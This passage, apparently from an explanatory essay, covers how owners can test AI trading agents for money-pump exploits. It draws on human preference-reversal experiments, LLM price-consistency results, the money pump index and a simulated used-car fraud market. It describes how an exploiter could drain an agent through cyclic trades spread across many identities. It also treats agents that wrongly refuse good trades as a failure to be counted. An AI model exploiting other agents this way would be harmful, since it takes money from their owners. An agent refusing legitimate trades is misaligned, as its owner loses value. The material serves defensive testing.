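### Cycles in human choices

Psychologists and economists have faced the same problem with people. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews four experiments in which 576 people chose between pairs drawn from three options, usually two gambles and a sum of money. Of 1,856 sets of three choices, 13.9% formed a cycle in one direction and 2.9% in the other. Someone choosing at random would produce both equally often, so the imbalance suggests a real pattern. But Braga warns that random elements in a rational person's choices can also produce errors that look systematic.

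Later studies disagree. *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010) allowed for errors and concluded that consistent rankings could still explain its data. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used lotteries designed to produce cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after considering noise as an explanation. An exploiter would also choose the goods most likely to produce a cycle, so a test on randomly chosen goods may make an agent look safer than it is.

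In the studies that Braga reviews, cycles were less common when the display made it harder to compare what two gambles would pay on the same draw. The owner should therefore present the test offers in the form the agent will see in its work.

### Measuring the fee on each leg

The most direct way to find the fee is to make real offers. The owner can offer C for A at 10 cents, 50 cents, $1 and $2, each in a new session, and note the highest fee the agent reliably accepts. The sum of the highest fees for the three trades is the most the agent can lose in one lap.

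Asking the agent what it would pay is quicker, but the answer can depend on how the question is asked. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described customers' preferences to six language models and asked them to price flights, apartments and hotel rooms for those customers. The models answered each of 300 questions fifteen times, with no memory of their earlier answers.

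One check compared the price of a direct swap with the total price of the same swap in two steps. Suppose a model would pay $30 to move from room X to room Y and $25 to move from Y to Z, but values Z at only $40 more than X when it compares them directly. If the model would also accept $40 for the return swap, an exploiter could charge $55 for the two steps, buy Z back for X plus $40, and keep $15.

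A second check compared the price of a swap with the difference between the model's separate prices for the two items. Suppose a model would pay up to $200 for Y and $140 for X when each is priced separately, but values Y at only $20 more than X when it compares them. An exploiter could buy X from the model for $140, sell it Y for $200, and then give it X and $20 in exchange for Y. The model would have X again and $40 less. An owner who tests only swaps would miss this pump, so the test should include separate sales and purchases.

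The table shows how often each check found a disagreement statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column gives the average error, as a share of the price, when Ford and colleagues fitted the best single set of values to the hotel answers.

| Model | Direct swap against two steps | Swap against separate prices | Error for hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 19.9% |
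| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 44.9% |

Even a perfectly consistent model would seem to disagree with itself in about 5% of comparisons, so Qwen's 6.2% is close to what chance would produce. But Qwen also has the largest error for hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes a disagreement harder to confirm. Failing few significance tests is therefore not enough reason for an owner to choose a model.

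The errors were smaller for flights and apartments, between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price. The models also didn't trade anything, and an agent may refuse a price it has said it would pay. The owner can tie a real trade to the agent's stated price with a procedure that Braga describes for selling. The seller names the lowest price they would accept, and the experimenter then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the named price, the seller sells the item for the amount offered. Otherwise, they keep it. Naming a false price can only make the seller's result worse. For an agent that buys, the owner can ask for the highest price it would pay, draw a random price, and let the agent buy at the random price if it is no higher than the stated one.

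### Running the pump nine ways

The owner can now run the pump with one partner, with three permanent partners (or two, if the cycle has an even number of legs), and with a new partner for every leg. The owner should test each version with no record, with a separate history for each partner, and with a record of the agent's own holdings, which makes nine combinations. If the pump runs for thirty-three laps of three legs, using a new partner for every leg takes ninety-nine identities. This is realistic, since one operator in the study of the ERC-8004 registry funded eighty accounts.

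If a language model handles the whole pump in one session, the conversation gives it a record of its trades even if the owner hasn't given it a memory. To test it with no record, the owner should start a new session for every offer and show the agent only its current holding. To test it with separate histories, the owner should also show it the earlier trades with the partner making the offer. To test it with a record of holdings, the owner should show it the best balance for each item and leave out the partners' names.

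The table gives the expected losses for an agent that starts with A and $100, pays $1 on each leg and follows its rule perfectly. With separate histories, the rule is to refuse any item the agent has already handed to the same partner.

| Partners | No record | Separate histories | Record of own holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat alone | $99 | $2 | $2 |
| Pat, Quinn and Ray | $99 | $99 | $2 |
| A new partner for every leg | $99 | $99 | $2 |

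A real agent may read the ledger and still break its rule by accepting the third trade, because it prefers A. The owner can check for this by running the test in the last column twice, once with the agent deciding for itself and once with a program that blocks any trade the rule forbids. If the agent loses $40 on its own but $2 with the program, the ledger is good enough and the agent is failing to use it.

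The test should continue after a refusal, because an exploiter would. The owner can repeat the offer under another name, change the wording, or charge nothing until the last leg. The owner can also start the agent with D (which is outside the cycle), rename the goods, restart the agent halfway through, or make the same offer to two copies of the agent at once. Each combination needs several runs, because an agent that sometimes decides at random might escape the pump once by luck.

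### Counting the good trades refused

The owner should mix good offers with the pump. One might be to trade D for the agent's C and $1, when the owner would pay $15 for that swap. Another might be a second coffee after the owner has drunk the first, or the return of A with enough money to restore the agent's earlier balance. Some of these offers should come from new identities, so that an agent that refuses all strangers scores poorly.

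The owner has to decide what each good offer is worth before the test. Otherwise it is easy to excuse a refusal afterwards as sensible caution. The last trade in a circle, which returns the agent to A, is the hardest to classify, because refusing it saves money but is a mistake if the owner has tried B and now wants A back. Testers should include both cases and tell the agent when the owner has changed their mind.

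How much each score matters depends on how often the agent meets an exploiter. Suppose it gets a thousand good offers, each worth $1 to the owner, for every attempted pump. If a defence wrongly refuses a tenth of those offers, the owner gives up $100 to prevent a loss of $99.

### Working out what an agent remembers

An owner who doesn't know how an agent keeps its records can often infer this from its losses. Each row in this table gives the agent's loss after thirty-three attempted laps.

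| Pat alone | Pat, Quinn and Ray | New partner for every leg | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | $99 | $99 | no working record |
| $2 | $99 | $99 | a list, for each partner, of items handed over |
| $2 | $3 | $99 | a best-balance record for each partner |
| $10 | $30 | $99 | a $10 loss cap for each partner |
| $10 | $10 | $10 | a $10 loss cap for the whole agent |
| $2 | $2 | $2 | a record of the agent's own holdings |
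| $0 | $0 | $0 | a consistent ranking, or refusal of every offer |

The third row shows why testing with three permanent partners is not enough. If Pat's history includes the agent's balance, it records that the agent had C and $99 after their first trade. When Pat offers C again on the second lap, accepting would leave the agent with C and only $96, so it refuses. The agent looks well protected because it has lost only $3, but it loses the full $99 when every leg uses a new name.

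An agent that loses nothing in any version of the test may have consistent preferences, or it may be refusing every trade. Its score for accepting good trades distinguishes the two cases.

If an agent with separate histories loses less to new partners than it does with no record, something other than those histories is protecting it. The agent may be recognising the accounts by their writing style, or it may have kept a note of its holdings elsewhere. The owner should find out which, because an exploiter can easily change how its accounts write but can't change what the agent used to own.

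### Finding a pump in past trades

For an agent that is already trading, the owner can look for inconsistencies in its logs. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, designed an index for this purpose, which they applied to shoppers. Suppose a shopper buys baskets x₁ to xₙ at prices p₁ to pₙ. Each basket cost at least as much as the next one would have cost at the same prices, and the last cost more than the first would have. The money pump index for this sequence is

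MPI = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where xₙ₊₁ means x₁. The top line is the amount someone could extract by selling the shopper each upgrade, and the bottom line is what the shopper spent. For Kader's shopper, who could lose $5 on purchases of $20, the index is 25%.

A single purchase cannot show an inconsistency, because when n is 1 the next basket is the same basket and the numerator is zero. Many purchases may also show none if they are all alike. Suppose each item in the split pump costs the agent $20, and the partner credits it $19 for the item it hands over. Pat's ledger then has thirty-three trades in which the agent took C for $20 when it could have had A for $19. The agent never chooses A in this ledger, so no sequence leads back to the start. Quinn's and Ray's ledgers look equally consistent.

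After pooling the three ledgers, the owner can see that the agent pays $1 extra for C over A, for B over C and for A over B. The index is 3/60, or 5%. Pooling has to cover every copy of the agent as well as every partner, or an exploiter could hide the cycle by using a different copy for each trade.

The index is still 5% after thirty-three laps, although the loss has grown from $3 to $99, so an owner should also report the loss in dollars. The index also measures what someone could take, whether or not anyone has taken it. Echenique and colleagues treat the trader who exploits the shopper as fictional, and take no position on whether such traders would drive inconsistent shoppers out of the market.

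An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, can miss a serious pump. It measures how far the agent's spending must be scaled down before the inconsistency disappears, so it depends on the smallest overpayment in the cycle, as a share of spending. Suppose the agent buys three items at $20 each and pays $5 extra on the first leg, $5 on the second and one cent on the third. Scaling down its spending by just over 0.05% cancels the third overpayment and breaks the cycle, so Afriat's index shows almost no inconsistency. An exploiter could still collect $10.01 a lap on $60 of spending, which gives a money pump index of 16.7%.

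Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of food purchases by 494 households at four American grocery stores. They found inconsistencies in 396 households, but the average index was about 6%, or $12.80 of a typical month's $213 food bill. Small price errors could explain the inconsistencies, since the data recorded shelf prices and some customers had used coupons. Assuming errors as large as the coupon discounts, none of the inconsistencies was statistically significant at the 5% level, though the test tends to miss real ones.

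An agent's log should contain the exact price of every trade, which rules out that explanation. Its owner's wishes may still have changed, and the grocery study suggests a way to check. If changing tastes caused the inconsistencies, the inconsistencies should be larger between seasons in which people want different things. For ice cream compared with all other food, the average index was 1.52% between summer and winter, lower than the 2.16% between winter and spring, so seasonal tastes did not explain the inconsistencies. An owner could similarly check whether inconsistencies are larger between trades made before and after a change in instructions than between trades made under the same instructions.

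They searched only for cycles of two, three or four purchases. Adding longer cycles raised the number of inconsistent households from 395 to 396, so the short cycles were enough to find nearly all of them. Checking only short cycles may not be enough when an agent faces an opponent, who can choose a long cycle to avoid detection.

### People who learn from being pumped

Experiments show how quickly people can learn to avoid an open money pump. Most of them use preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. In a typical pair, the first gamble offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and the second an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many people choose the first but ask more money for the second. In an early experiment that Braga reviews, 42.5% of responses followed this pattern, while 3.1% chose the second gamble but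 asked more for the first.

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a man prefers Bet B to Bet A but values A at 550 points and B at 400. He says he just likes to go with the sure thing. The interviewer then proposes a "money pump game" in which someone sells him A for 550 points, swaps it for B, and buys B back for 400, gaining 150 points. The cycle has three holdings (A, B and no bet), and a different partner could handle each trade.

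*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes several experiments in which people lost money this way. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), Chu and Chu made participants with inconsistent answers go through the losing trades. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit and avoided the same mistake with new gambles.

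In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices, including gambles on environmental experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, people learned from being told about money pumps, without losing any money themselves.

How they learned matters for a split pump. Cherry and colleagues found that people stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they stated. If the man in the interview cut his price for A from 550 points to below 400, three strangers could not pump him any more than one could. If he had only learned to distrust the interviewer, anyone else could still pump him. The lesson can also affect other trades, since Cherry and Shogren found that people later put lower values on long-shot gambles outside the experiment. Whether this makes them refuse good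 bets depends on whether their earlier values were too high.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that these results explain how people behave in ordinary markets. In the laboratory, participants clearly lose money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss. They argue that such open pumping is rare elsewhere except in confidence tricks, which people avoid with simple habits like ignoring unsolicited offers. In their experiment, people traded repeatedly in markets where nobody pumped them. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversal did not decrease.

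An agent probably learns less from a split pump than from an open one. It loses the same amount, but no single partner has traded with it around the full cycle, and the exploiter can wait days between trades. An owner could test this by running an open pump on the agent with one partner, then a split pump in new sessions. The owner should run the split pump both with and without notes from the open one, because an agent that starts each session afresh can't learn from an earlier loss unless the lesson is saved.

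### False sellers in a used-car market

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) also tests language models against a trader with several names, but for fraud, in a simulated used-car market. The market had twelve sellers and twelve buyers and ran for fifty rounds. One dishonest trader controlled zero, three, six or nine of the sellers, depending on the run. It advertised cars as being in better condition than they were, and wrote in a different style under each name.

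Each round, buyers saw up to five listings and could buy one car. In the main results, they also saw the sellers' reputations. They could see their own last ten purchases, with the sellers anonymized. After each purchase, the buyer could vote for or against the seller, whose reputation was the share of favourable votes among the last ten. When a false seller's reputation fell below 0.3, the trader retired that name and opened a new one with a reputation of 0.8.

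Gemini 3 Flash played all the sellers, and the buyers were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. With three false sellers out of twelve, the dishonest trader received less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, the trader's share was between 10% and 17%, and most of the revenue still went to the three honest sellers. The share was higher when Claude or GPT did the buying. Buyers became more cautious as fraud spread, and the number of bids per round fell from about ten with three false sellers to six with nine.

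Each fraud gave these buyers a reason to vote against the seller, because a bad car is a bad purchase on its own. The victim of a split pump is satisfied with every swap, so no single trade gives it such a reason. Karten and colleagues measured fraud, Ford and colleagues measured stated prices, and Chawla and colleagues measured choices that involved no money. None of them ran a split pump, so their percentages don't show how much an agent would lose to one.

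Karten and colleagues also told some buyers to be more sceptical. These buyers compared the price with the usual range for the claimed condition, checked whether the seller's reputation fitted the description, and looked for patterns across listings. With six false sellers and Gemini as the buyer, this cut the dishonest trader's share of revenue by roughly 30% without much change in the number of trades. The buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Comparing price with condition works whatever name the seller uses, but it wouldn't stop a split pump, in which each item is what the partner says it is.

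They then trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to be a sceptical buyer. It detected 92% of the false sellers, up from 88% before training, but still bought from them 11% of the time. Its rate of buying from honest sellers varied between 17% and 33% during training. A buyer who sees five listings and can buy only one car must pass over at least four, so these low rates don't mean it refused most of the good trades. To count the good trades it refused, the researchers would have needed to compare each purchase with the best honest car on offer in that round.
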